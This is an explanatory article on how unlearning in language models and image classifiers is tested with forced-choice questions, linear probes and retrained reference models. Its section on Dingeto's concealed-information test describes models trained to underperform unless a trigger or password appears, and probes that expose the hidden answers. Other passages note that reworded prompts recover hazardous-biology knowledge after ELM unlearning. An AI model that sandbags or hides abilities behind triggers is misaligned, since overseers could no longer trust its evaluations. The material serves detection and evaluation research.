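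The consistency term, on the left, pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 every time, so the confidence term, on the right, pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05.

Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.2 leaves the loss unchanged, so the trained probe may give high values to true texts or to false ones. Lynch and colleagues trained contrast probes on the "Who's Harry Potter" model and used labels only afterwards, to determine which end of the scale meant "true". A probe can also reach a low loss by tracking any other property that one text in each pair has and the other lacks, such as naming the more common instrument. Lynch and colleagues found that these probes were less stable from layer to layer in the unlearned model, and suggest that some may have learned such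 a property.

A membership probe predicts whether a text belongs to the forget set. Goel and colleagues trained one on each layer and scored it by the area under the ROC curve. Every sentence in Brenwick's biography gets the same label, whether it is about her cello or her birthplace. A high score shows that the hidden states for forget-set text differ from those for other text. They can differ because the model recognizes a name or topic, even if it holds no particular fact about it. Goel and colleagues say they studied only membership and leave specific sensitive attributes to later work.

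A model that was never trained on the forget set might still pass a membership test, because its training data would have included the retained novelists but not the others. A result in the same paper suggests that this effect is small on TOFU. Goel and colleagues also estimated how much membership information two probes can read from both the original and the changed model when their predictions have to agree. For a Llama model retrained without the forget set, the estimate was only 0.002 bits. This is a lower bound, however, so the true amount could be higher.

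### Why a probe can succeed where the output fails

Suppose hidden states have only two entries, r₁ and r₂, and the model has to answer yes or no to statements about Brenwick. In this toy model r₂ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while r₁ has nothing to do with truth. The output layer computes

logit of "yes" = r₁ + 3r₂

logit of "no" = −r₁ + 3r₂

| Statement | r₁ | r₂ | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
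|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She played the cello | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| She wrote novels | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| She played the flute | 1 | −1 | −2 | −4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| She played the trumpet | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The model outputs "yes" for every statement. Changing r₂ moves both logits by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. A forced choice between the cello and the flute does not distinguish them either, because "yes" has a probability of 0.88 for both. But a logistic probe with weights 0 and 2 and no constant term separates every true statement from the false ones.

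The raw logits are also much higher for the true statements, so a tester who could get them before the softmax step could identify the true statements without any hidden states. If the output layer multiplied r₂ by 0 instead of 3, this would no longer work, and only the hidden state would distinguish the statements.

Qwen3-0.6B produced the same pattern of scores, though not necessarily for this reason. It answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials, and since "yes" was correct in half of them, it scored 50 per cent. A probe on its hidden states scored 89.8 per cent. The area under the ROC curve was 0.964 for the probe and 0.76 for a classifier that used only the words of the items, so wording could explain part of the probe's success, but probably not all of it.

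Later layers can also discard information before it reaches the output. A probe on layer 16 may recover information about the cello even if the last hidden state no longer contains it. This can happen with any output layer.

Conversely, the model may not use what the probe reads. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tested this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model that had memorized seven text sequences. The researchers trained a probe to detect signs of memorization, then removed its direction from the hidden states at one layer:

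h′ = h − (h·u)u

where u is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. After this, h′ has no component along u. The memorization signal at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model went on reciting the texts. The average log-probability of a memorized token fell by at most 0.116, which means that its typical probability was still at least 89 per cent of what it had been. Later layers also partly rebuilt the signal. With seven sequences and one tiny model this is a small experiment, but it warns against treating a probe's direction as the place where the model keeps a fact.

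### A theorem on insensitive output layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues generalize the idea of an axis that the output layer ignores. Let W be the output layer's matrix in their formula V = WR + b, and let v be a direction in the space of hidden states, written as a vector of length 1. Moving the hidden state one unit along v changes the logits by Wv, which has one entry for each token. They call v ε-insensitive if some number λ satisfies

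|(Wv)ᵢ − λ| ≤ ε for every token i

A step along v changes all logits by almost the same amount. In the toy example, a step along the r₂ axis raises both logits by exactly 3, so λ is 3 and ε can be 0.

Now let S stand for the meaning of the correct answer, which varies from question to question. Reisizadeh and colleagues write the hidden state as

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

where r₀ is the average hidden state, μ_S is the average shift along v when the answer is S, ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ covers all directions at right angles to v. Their theorem gives two bounds on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

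I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Z is the next token, C is the prompt with any answer text so far, and τ² is the variance of ζ. N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, a measure of spread that equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. For example, if μ_S is normally distributed with variance 4, τ² = 1, and ε = 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 1.16 bits about the answer, and the output carries at most 0.0006 bits beyond what the prompt reveals.

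The lower bound comes from looking at the hidden state only along v, where the signal μ_S is mixed with the noise ζ. More spread in the signal or less noise means more information. The upper bound comes from comparing two possible answers. Switching between them changes all logits by a common amount, which softmax cancels, plus an uneven part no larger than ε times the difference between the answers' shifts. This uneven part is so small that it can barely change the next-token distribution.

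The theorem assumes that ζ is normal and that ζ and ξ are independent of both the prompt and the answer. It covers one decoding step and the final hidden state, though Reisizadeh and colleagues say it extends naturally to whole answers.

These conditions weaken the result as evidence about real models. If S has finitely many values, such as four instruments, then so does μ_S, and its entropy power and the lower bound are both zero, even if a probe could read the instrument perfectly. The independence assumption also cannot hold exactly, because a language model computes its hidden state from the prompt, so once the prompt is fixed, there is no random variation left for ζ to describe.

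Another problem with the upper bound is that it measures only what the output adds for someone who already has the prompt. The output depends only on the prompt and random sampling, so it adds nothing, whatever the output layer does. This holds even if the model always names the right instrument. A small value therefore cannot distinguish a model that hides the answer from one that gives it.

An ordinary output matrix will generally have no direction in which the hidden state can change without affecting the output probabilities, though it may have some that come close. Such a direction would have to move every logit equally, which sets one equation for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and a hidden state usually has only a few thousand entries, so there are far more equations than free entries.

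### Comparing the three kinds of test

| Test | Access needed | Labels needed | Whose reading is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | Written answers | Right answers, to grade the replies | The model's, including its choice of what to write |
| Forced choice | Usually logits | Right answers and plausible wrong ones, to grade the ranking | The model's, limited to the given options |
| Linear probe | Hidden states, which usually means the weights | Labelled examples to train on and others to score | The examiner's, through a separate classifier |

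A contrast probe needs only enough labels to fix its direction and grade it, and a membership probe needs no answers at all.

The last column shows why the tests can disagree about one model. In questioning and forced choice, the model has to use its own knowledge, and any step between the hidden state and the answer may cause a failure. With a probe, the examiner supplies the final step, a classifier. The probe can therefore succeed where the model's own output layer fails, but part of that success may come from the classifier rather than the model, so careful examiners also run control tasks with arbitrary labels.

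Goel and colleagues compare probing a model to auditing a program's source code, and testing its written answers to attacking the program from outside. They argue that a developer or regulator who needs proof of deletion should have access to the model's internals. The comparison is slightly too favourable to probes, because source code specifies what a program will do, while a probe gives one examiner's reading of vectors that the model may use differently.

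The need for labels also affects what a successful probe shows about the risk of extraction. A tester who trains a probe on 400 forgotten novelists must already know which instrument each one played, and an attacker might not. But an attacker could train a truth probe on retained novelists, as in the grammar experiment, and use it to rank possible instruments for Brenwick. If the cello ranked first, the attacker would have learned something new from the model. When a model's weights are public, a high score is therefore more worrying from a probe trained only on retained facts than from one trained on the forget set.

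## What the two tests find in unlearned models

A model passes an unlearning test if it scores no better than a model without the knowledge would, and fails if it scores clearly better. The results depend largely on the unlearning method. A model trained to write something else in place of the removed material often still picks the right answer in a forced choice, and a linear probe can usually still find that answer in its hidden states. RMU disturbs the hidden states, and models unlearned with it tend to score close to chance on both tests.

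The first experiments date from 2024 and mostly used Llama-2 models. Work from 2025 and 2026 covers more methods and models, and includes a comparison of unlearned models with models whose knowledge is only concealed.

### Substitute text

Eldan and Russinovich made the "Who's Harry Potter" model from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 and judged it by a familiarity score. The model continues a short passage about the characters, and GPT-4 grades the continuation from 0 to 3. A continuation gets a 3 if it contains a name or other detail that is unique to the books and absent from the prompt. It gets a 2 if it brings in a typical theme, such as wizardry, that the prompt did not hint at. The score is

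familiarity = (n₃ + 0.2 n₂)/n

where n₃ and n₂ are the numbers of continuations graded 3 and 2, and n is the total. If 8 continuations out of 100 get a 3 and 5 get a 2, the score is 0.09. Lynch and colleagues give this same figure for the unlearned model. It is 77 per cent below the original model's score, which must therefore have been about 0.4.

To score well, a model has to write names and details from the books, which Eldan and Russinovich had trained it not to do. Lynch and colleagues therefore built a test that a model can answer without writing any of those words. With GPT-4's help, they collected 1,239 trivia questions, each with a right answer, an easy wrong answer, and a hard wrong answer that is more plausible and closer to the world of the books. The model sees the right answer and one of the wrong ones in random order and has to reply "A" or "B".

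On this test, the unlearned model came much closer to the original than one would expect from the familiarity scores. The test was slightly stricter than a true forced choice because grading required an exact match, so the model could lose points by writing something other than a letter.

Lynch and colleagues used the same questions for the probes. They trained a separate probe on the last token's hidden state at every layer of both models. They trained one set of probes with labels and another as contrast probes, then compared the accuracy of both sets with that of the models' own replies.

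| Probe | Easy wrong answers | Hard wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | Similar accuracy in both models, well above the original's own replies | Slightly lower accuracy in the unlearned model, but still above the original's own replies |
| Contrast | Similar accuracy in both models, above the original's own replies, but much lower at some layers of the unlearned model | Barely as good as each model's own replies, and erratic from layer to layer in both |

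The hard questions deserve more weight because someone who had never read the books could rule out many of the wrong answers to the easy ones. On the hard questions, the probes trained with labels did show a small loss. Unlearning probably weakened some of the model's knowledge and left most of it intact. The study can show that unlearning changed little, but without a reference model that was never trained on the books, it can't separate knowledge of the books from good guessing in either model.

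Other results from the same study suggest that the training changed the model's vocabulary more than its knowledge. Familiarity also fell in four of five related fields, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films, so the model had become less likely to write content that the training was not meant to remove. After the model was fine-tuned on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series, its familiarity score came close to the original model's. This second result is weaker evidence of retained knowledge, because the sentences supplied many of the names that raise the score.

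### Random labels

Also in 2024, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas tried to remove skills instead of facts. They used the base version of Llama-2 7B and 21 tasks, and limited every question to one right answer and one wrong answer. For each task, they first fine-tuned the model to do the task well, then trained it on the same questions with randomly chosen answers. Their forced-choice test used new questions and counted the answer with the higher average token likelihood as the model's choice.

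They measure the loss with a forget ratio:

forget ratio = (accuracy before − accuracy after)/(accuracy before − 0.5)

The ratio is 1 if accuracy fell to chance and 0 if it did not fall. If accuracy is 55 per cent after the random labels, the ratio is 0.89 for a model that was at 95 per cent before, but only 0.17 for one that was at 56 per cent.

On the questions used for the random labels, the model's answers became close to random. On new questions from the same tasks, the results varied widely, as these six tasks show.

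| Task | What the model has to judge | Accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | School science questions | 86% |
| SciQ | Science questions | 76% |
| PIQA | How to do everyday physical things | 69% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science questions | 50% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 50% |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 50% |

The scores of 50 per cent partly reflect a stopping rule. Training ended after 100 passes through the data, or earlier if accuracy on the test questions dropped below 50 per cent. A score of 50 per cent therefore shows that the model's accuracy fell to chance, but not that it would have stayed there with more training.

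Forgetting spread further to new questions when the model had been less confident in its right answers and when its hidden states varied less from one question to the next, though both relationships were weak. The difficulty of a task did not predict how much the model would forget. After training on random answers to science questions, the model was still good at other science questions but answered at random when judging whether one text implied another.

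Zhang, Choshen and Andreas then trained a linear truth probe on the model's hidden states. Probe accuracy was about the same before and after the model was trained on random labels, even on tasks where the forced-choice score had dropped to chance. On those tasks, the model passed the forced-choice test for unlearning but not the probe test.

A plausible reason is that training on random labels doesn't reward erasing the difference between right and wrong answers. The model only has to stop using that difference when it picks an answer, like the toy output layer described earlier.

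How much this shows about stored knowledge depends on the task. In RTE, both texts are in the prompt, so a model needs little more than a grasp of language to compare them. The probe itself might learn to make the comparison from hidden states that represent the two texts well. In ARC Challenge, the answer is not in the prompt, so a probe that works there is better evidence that the model has kept something it learned. The experiment tested only multiple-choice skills, and the results might differ for a fact such as the one about Oda Brenwick's cello.

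The same tasks resisted forgetting when the researchers used flipped labels instead of random ones, and the trends were broadly similar in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and the much smaller GPT-2. These checks rule out some obvious objections, but they covered only the models' choices, not the probes.

### Outdated code

*Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) examined the same question in models that write code. Software libraries sometimes retire functions, but a model that learned from older code keeps suggesting them. If a library replaced `load_table` with `read_table`, for example, its developers would want the model to stop writing `load_table`.

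The researchers applied four unlearning recipes to code models with about 7 billion parameters, quantized to store their weights at lower precision. The recipes were supervised fine-tuning, gradient ascent with retain-set training, ReLearn, and a form of task-vector editing, which adds or subtracts a set of weight differences. In every unlearned model, linear probes separated deprecated from current usage about as well as in the base model.

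Telling old calls from new ones is an easier task for a probe than finding Brenwick's instrument. Old and new calls often have different names, so a probe might separate them by name even in a model that had never learned which were out of date. The match with the base model shows that unlearning didn't change this distinction in the hidden states, but it doesn't show that the model could still write the old calls.

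In a second experiment, models from two families began to write deprecated calls again after a small amount of fine-tuning, and this happened with two libraries. If the fine-tuning examples contain old calls, some of this rebound is new learning. Even so, the two results together make it unlikely that the recipes had removed much. They also extend the 2024 findings, which came from a single set of novels and academic question sets, to newer methods and a practical use.

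### RMU and ELM on hazardous biology

In 2024, Li and colleagues found that linear probes recovered no meaningful information about the right answers from the hidden states of a model unlearned with RMU. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* repeated the probe test in 2025 and got the same result. It also compared probes with written answers and logits on the same questions from the biology part of WMDP.

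The base model, Zephyr-7B, answered 66.5 per cent of these questions correctly. After RMU, its score depended on whether the researchers used its written replies or its logits. They accepted a written reply only if the model's next token was exactly A, B, C or D, and they calculated the logit score by WMDP's usual rule. Splitting the questions by the form of the reply shows where the two scores differ.

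| Model's reply | Share of questions | Correct as written | Correct by letter logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four letters | 36.9% | 38.7% | 38.9% |
| Anything else | 63.1% | 0% | 25.2% |
| All replies | 100% | 14.3% | 30.2% |

The written score is the share of valid replies multiplied by their accuracy:

0.369 × 0.387 = 0.143

The logit score adds the questions with invalid replies:

0.369 × 0.389 + 0.631 × 0.252 = 0.302

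The written score of 14.3 per cent is far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because 63.1 per cent of the model's replies were invalid and could not count as correct. The low score therefore does not show that the model was avoiding the right answers. The researchers correct for the invalid replies in their main chart by crediting each one with 25 per cent, which raises the written score to about 30 per cent.

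The breakdown also shows whether the invalid replies hide knowledge. If they did, the letter logits should favour the right answer on those questions too, but they were right 25.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate of guessing. RMU had broken the format of the replies, and the forced-choice test found no hidden knowledge on those questions.

When the model gave a valid reply, it scored well above chance. It answered about 470 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions with a letter and got about 182 of them right, a score of 38.7 per cent with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. RMU may have disrupted the model less on these questions because they looked less like the text used for unlearning, so that both the answer format and some knowledge survived. The questions may also be easier to guess. Over all 1,273 questions, the logit score of 30.2 per cent is more than four standard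 errors above the 25 per cent expected by chance, so RMU brought this model near to chance but not quite to it.

The researchers ran the same comparison on a Zephyr model unlearned with ELM (erasure of language memory), which makes a model less likely to write text that shows knowledge of a topic. This model also scored about 30 per cent, both on its written answers and on its logits. Format could not explain the low score, because about 90 per cent of its replies were in the right format. Judged by these figures alone, ELM had removed as much knowledge as RMU and left the model better able to reply in the right format.

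But rewording the prompts recovered some of the ELM model's knowledge. Written answers, logits and probes all improved, so rewording changed the hidden states as well as the replies. The RMU model showed no comparable improvement, and its logit score stayed between 26 and 34 per cent across 18 rewordings and translations. The ELM result shows that probes, like forced-choice tests, can miss knowledge under one wording that they detect under another, because hidden states depend on the prompt.

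Several other methods brought versions of Llama-3 8B close to chance. Tamper attack resistance (TAR) aims to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. Representation rerouting changes hidden states, as RMU does. PullBack and proJect (PB&J) is a more recent method. The table gives each model's forced-choice score on WMDP biology and on tinyMMLU, a 100-question test of general knowledge.

| Method | WMDP biology | tinyMMLU |
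|---|---|---|
| TAR | 27.1% | 49.6% |
| RMU | 27.7% | 56.0% |
| PB&J | 32.3% | 61.2% |
| Representation rerouting | 32.4% | 58.5% |
| ELM | 33.0% | 57.4% |

The ELM version of this model also recovered knowledge under rewording, but its score on the ordinary questions is within a point of two methods that did not, so the second column alone gives no reason to single it out. The researchers suspect that TAR's low biology score comes partly from a general loss of ability, and its tinyMMLU score is some evidence for this. But tinyMMLU has only 100 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 5 points, so most of the differences in the last column could be chance.

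### Concealed answers and lost ones

A low score is easier to interpret if the same test gives a high score on a model that knows the answer and conceals it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, September 2026) makes this comparison by adapting the concealed information test from criminal investigation. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and measures whether the suspect's body reacts more strongly to it. Dingeto instead shows a model answer options and measures its hidden states.

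The readout starts from questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each question, it takes the hidden state at the last token of every option and computes how the right option differs from the average wrong one. Averaging over questions gives a direction:

w = average of [x(right option) − mean x(wrong options)]

where x is a hidden state at a chosen layer. For a new question, the readout picks the option with the largest w·x. This is a linear truth probe that ranks options, with a direction computed by subtraction instead of logistic regression. It needs very little training data. With ten known questions, it already identified 82 per cent of the answers that one model was concealing.

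Dingeto calls the share of right picks recognition and compares it with an unknown-item baseline, which is the readout's score on questions that the model never knew. The comparison matters because the baseline is usually above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Across eight models that Dingeto told to give false answers, the baseline ranged from 0.28 to 0.40, while recognition of the concealed answers ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. Using the baseline avoids having to train another model as a never-trained reference, but it is an imperfect substitute because questions that a model knows may also be easier to guess from their wording than questions it does not know.

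The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. Dingeto fine-tuned one copy to underperform by answering wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger. Other researchers had built two more models with concealed abilities. One answers well only after a password, and the other was trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts hidden states to block certain outputs.

| Gemma-2-9B model | Questions | Recognition | Unknown-item baseline |
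|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to underperform without a trigger | MMLU | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Locked with a password | WMDP | 0.93 | About 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken | WMDP | 0.90 | About 0.30 |
| Unlearned with RMU | WMDP | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Before RMU, recognition on the last row was 0.85. The fall does not come from a difference between the two sets of questions, since the RMU model also scored low in a stricter reanalysis that used WMDP for both models. In that reanalysis, recognition was 0.89 for a model trained to underperform (baseline 0.36) and 0.30 for the RMU model (baseline 0.34). A control meant to confirm that the readout still worked scored 0.75 for the RMU model, so a faulty readout is unlikely to explain the low score.

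Recognition was 0.50 above the baseline before RMU unlearning and 0.04 above it afterwards, so the best estimate is that 8 per cent of the advantage remained. This result still comes from a single run, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the recognition score after unlearning is 0.30 to 0.49. At the top of that interval, 28 per cent of the advantage would remain.

A separate run applied RMU only to cybersecurity. Recognition in that field fell to 0.34, below the baseline of 0.42. It also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry. Dingeto describes the erasure as specific to the target because answers in the other two fields stayed readable. That is partly fair, but losses of 23 and 25 points are large for fields the run did not target.

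Dingeto also tested biology knowledge in RMU and NPO models that others had released.

| Base model | Before unlearning | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The baseline for Qwen was 0.35, so both methods reached it. This is an exception to the general pattern, because NPO works by lowering the probability of answers. Dingeto notes that the released models had forgotten more than they should have, so general damage may explain some of the fall.

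The Zephyr figures also complicate the case for RMU, since the model seems to keep some information after unlearning. In the 2025 experiments, layer-by-layer probes found no meaningful information in a Zephyr model after RMU, but Dingeto's readout still picked the right option on 46 per cent of the questions (interval 39 to 52). The results may differ because recognition covers only questions that the model knew before unlearning, where there is more to find. They may also differ because Dingeto's readout, like other truth probes, does not need the model to match its knowledge to a letter.

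Dingeto also checked whether the model uses w, the direction that the readout finds. Adding w to the hidden states at a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. This makes the readout more convincing than a probe that finds a pattern with no effect on the model's answers, though Dingeto does not claim that the model depends on w.

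The probe's results depended heavily on the layer. When Gemma-2-9B followed an instruction to give false answers, recognition was near the baseline in the early layers, rose to 0.85 at layer 24 of 43, and fell back towards the baseline near the output. A tester who probed only the last layer would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer knew the answers.

### Why RMU passes more often

The most likely explanation is that substitute text, random labels and refusal training all reward a change in the words the model produces. The model can make that change in its last few layers and leave the middle layers, where probes tend to work best, mostly unchanged. This would explain why probes do so well on the "Who's Harry Potter" model, and why the refusal-trained model that Gu and colleagues tested could decline questions and still choose the right options.

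RMU trains a model to change its hidden states at a chosen layer. Every later layer then receives disturbed vectors, so the output layer and the probe both lose the answer. The two tests are therefore less independent than they look. When an RMU model passes both, a single disturbance may have produced both results, so the second test adds less evidence than it would for a model unlearned with substitute text. The disturbance also may not remove the fact from the weights, and Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back.

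This pattern has many exceptions, so knowing the unlearning method does not replace running the tests. Random labels lowered some forced-choice scores to chance, but the probes still worked. ELM passed at first but failed when the prompts changed. NPO, an output-based method, lowered recognition to the baseline in one model but only part of the way in another. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger models may have more ways to represent the same fact.

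The most instructive exception is the circuit-broken model, where recognition was 0.90 even though circuit breaking acts on hidden states, as RMU does, and might be expected to make a probe fail. The difference may be that the right prompt could still elicit the model's ability, so its training had to preserve the knowledge somewhere. Disturbing hidden states is therefore not enough to prevent a probe from reading an answer that the model still uses.

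## When a high score does not show retained knowledge

The circuit-broken model's recognition score of 0.90 is convincing because the same readout scored only about 0.30 on questions whose answers the model had never known. Without such a comparison, a high score is weak evidence of retained knowledge. A probe may have learned the answers from its own training labels, the options may reveal the right answer, or the model may infer it from facts the developer let it keep. Testers have separate controls for the first two problems, and they can detect all three by running the same test on a model that was never trained on the forget set.

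### Probes that learn the answers from their labels

In the earlier example, the tester trained the probe on 400 novelists and scored it on 100 others. Suppose the tester instead writes ten versions of the question about each of the 500 novelists, trains a four-way probe to predict the instrument from eight of the versions, and scores it on the other two. Every novelist now appears in the probe's training data. The hidden states probably reflect the name in the question, and each vector has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can learn from the labels alone which name goes with which instrument. It could then predict "cello" for Oda Brenwick even if the model had lost the fact.

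John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that predict grammatical properties of words, such as part of speech. Their control task gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels only by memorizing them. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

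For the novelists, the tester would draw a random instrument for each name, keep it for all ten versions of the question, and train a second probe of the same type on these labels. The results for two types of probe might look like this:

| Probe | Real instruments | Random instruments | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly regularized | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Heavily regularized | 76% | 30% | 46 points |

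The first probe is more accurate, but it can memorize almost any list of instruments, so its 88 per cent score is weak evidence about the model. The second probe's 76 per cent is much better evidence because that probe can hardly memorize at all. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, an early language model, were not selective, and that some forms of regularization made them more so.

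If the tester keeps whole novelists out of the probe's training data, as in the original example, the probe cannot memorize their instruments. Accuracy on random labels then falls to the chance level of 25 per cent for any probe, so the control task provides no extra information. High selectivity also doesn't show how the model got the information.

### Options that give the answer away without the question

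An answer-only baseline measures how well a model can pick the correct answer from the options alone. The tester removes the question and makes the model choose among the options. If an unlearned model scores 45 per cent with the questions and 43 per cent without them, the 45 per cent is well above chance, but the questions added only 2 points. For a truth probe, the tester can train a second probe on the answers without their questions, or train a classifier on the words instead of the hidden states. The words-only classifier in the Qwen3-0.6B study was a control of this kind.

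The options-only baseline can overstate guessing when the options are full statements. A model that retains facts about Brenwick can choose "Oda Brenwick played the cello" without seeing a question. Running the same baseline on a model never trained on those facts helps separate guessing from retained knowledge. If that model also does well, the wording probably contains a clue. If it scores at chance, the unlearned model probably used retained knowledge to choose the statement.

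The baseline can also miss clues that depend on the question and the options together. For example, a question about what Brenwick played in her string quartet rules out the flute and the trumpet, but a model given only the four instruments can't use that clue.

### Answers inferred from retained facts

The retain set might include a biography of Brenwick's brother, which says that he and two friends play two violins and a viola, and that Oda completes their string quartet. A model that knows which instruments make up a string quartet can work out that she plays the cello. It could then pass a forced-choice test on her instrument, and a probe might find the answer in its hidden states, even if unlearning had removed everything it learned from her own biography.

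Neither of the previous controls would detect this, but a comparison with a model trained only on the retain set could, because that model's training data also includes the brother's biography. If that model also chooses the cello, the unlearned model's answer is not evidence of residual knowledge.

The developer may still object to an answer inferred from a document outside the forget set. Such an answer is not a failure of unlearning if Brenwick asked for the deletion of one document. But if the aim is to stop people from learning how to do something dangerous, an inferred answer does as much harm as a remembered one, and the developer would have to add the brother's biography to the forget set too. Comparison with the never-trained model shows whether the forget set still affects the answers, but not whether the answers are safe.

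### Subtracting the score of the never-trained reference

Suppose the original model scores 90 per cent on a test, the unlearned model 70 per cent, and the never-trained reference 65 per cent. The residual share is the part of the original model's advantage over the reference that remains after unlearning:

(70 − 65)/(90 − 65) = 20 per cent

If the tester used a chance level of 25 per cent instead of the reference, the result would be (70 − 25)/(90 − 25), or 69 per cent. Most of this apparent retention comes from questions that a model can answer without having trained on the forget set.

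Under a simple assumption, the 20 per cent also has a meaning in terms of facts. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the facts and always gets those right, and gets the rest right as often as the reference does. If a is the model's accuracy and r is the reference's, then

a = k + (1 − k)r, so k = (a − r)/(1 − r)

The original model would know 71 per cent of the facts and the unlearned model 14 per cent, about a fifth as many. These figures are approximate because knowledge comes in degrees.

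A difference of 5 points can also easily arise by chance. On a test of 400 questions, its standard error is about 3.3 points if the two models' errors are independent. The 95 per cent interval runs from −1.5 to 11.5 points, which is consistent with anything from complete removal to a residual share of almost half. A 5-point difference would equal two standard errors only with about 700 questions. Comparing the models question by question usually reduces the number needed, because they tend to get the same questions wrong.

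Two reference models trained on the same data with different random seeds can get different scores, and adding more questions does not remove this variation, so a tester should train several. Each should have the same starting point and training recipe as the original model, and the tester should fit a new probe to each model in the same way.

### Image classifiers that never saw the forgotten class

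Some of the most detailed comparisons with retrained references come from image classifiers rather than language models. These classifiers sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, and it is practical to retrain them from scratch. The classifier has to forget one class, such as airplanes, and researchers train the reference only on pictures of the other classes.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden states, using labelled pictures from all ten classes, including the forgotten one. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class. UNSIR damages the network's weights with artificial noise, then repairs them on the retain set. SCRUB trains the network to differ from the original on the forget set and match it elsewhere. NegGrad+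 combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set.

| Network | Its own output | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0% | 92.5% |
| Unlearned with UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% |

The retrained network scores 77.4 per cent on the probe without ever having seen the forgotten class, so the high probe scores of all four methods do not by themselves show that the methods failed. Gao and colleagues attribute the retrained network's score largely to feature transfer, since the features a network uses to recognize birds, ships and trucks also pick out airplanes. Measured against that score, random labels left a residual share of 91 per cent and UNSIR 48 per cent, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ left none that the probe could detect.

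The formula's residual share is meaningless when the original network has no advantage over the retrained one for unlearning to remove. When the same researchers removed one class from CIFAR-100, the retrained network scored 85.2 per cent on the probe and the original scored 75.0. The forgotten class has only 100 test pictures, so noise may explain part of this difference.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, used a probe that only has to decide whether a picture belongs to the forgotten class. This two-way decision is easier than a ten-way one, so the probe's scores are not comparable with the 77.4 per cent above. For a CIFAR-10 network retrained without the class, the probe scored 83.3 per cent in one experiment and 82.8 per cent in the main comparison. Yu and colleagues therefore report the "forgetting gap", the unlearned network's probe score minus the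 retrained one's. For boundary unlearning, which shifts the classifier's decision boundary, the probe scored 86.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 94.7 per cent on a set of chest X-rays. These scores are about 8 points apart, but the forgetting gap is 4 points on CIFAR-10 and about 15 on the X-rays.

A tester can't take a reference score from someone else's experiment, because the reference can vary a great deal even on the same dataset with the same type of network. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, also used a ten-way probe on CIFAR-10, but their retrained network scored only 45.1 per cent, compared with 77.4 for Gao and colleagues. Their networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, and they trained the probe for only ten passes through the data, so either choice may have contributed. One of their unlearned networks scored 70.2 per cent, which is a residual share of 47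 per cent by their own reference but would look like complete removal by Gao and colleagues' reference.

Yong and colleagues also trained ten reference networks to see how much retrained networks differ from one another. Their SCRUB network scored 46.0 per cent on the probe, almost exactly matching the reference. They then compared networks using centered kernel alignment, which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks arrange the same pictures. On pictures of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained networks scored between 0.78 and 0.84, but SCRUB averaged only 0.52 when compared with them. An unlearned network can therefore match the reference on a probe and still differ from it in other ways.

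Researchers disagree about whether the reference should be the target. Gao and colleagues try to push probe accuracy below it, and one of their methods reached 31.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a small loss of accuracy on the other classes. Yu and colleagues argue that absolute probe scores are uninformative and that only the gap from the reference matters. When the goal is to meet a duty to delete data, the reference is the better target, because going below it means removing features that the network could have learned without the deleted pictures. A developer who wants to block an ability altogether might have a reason to go below it.

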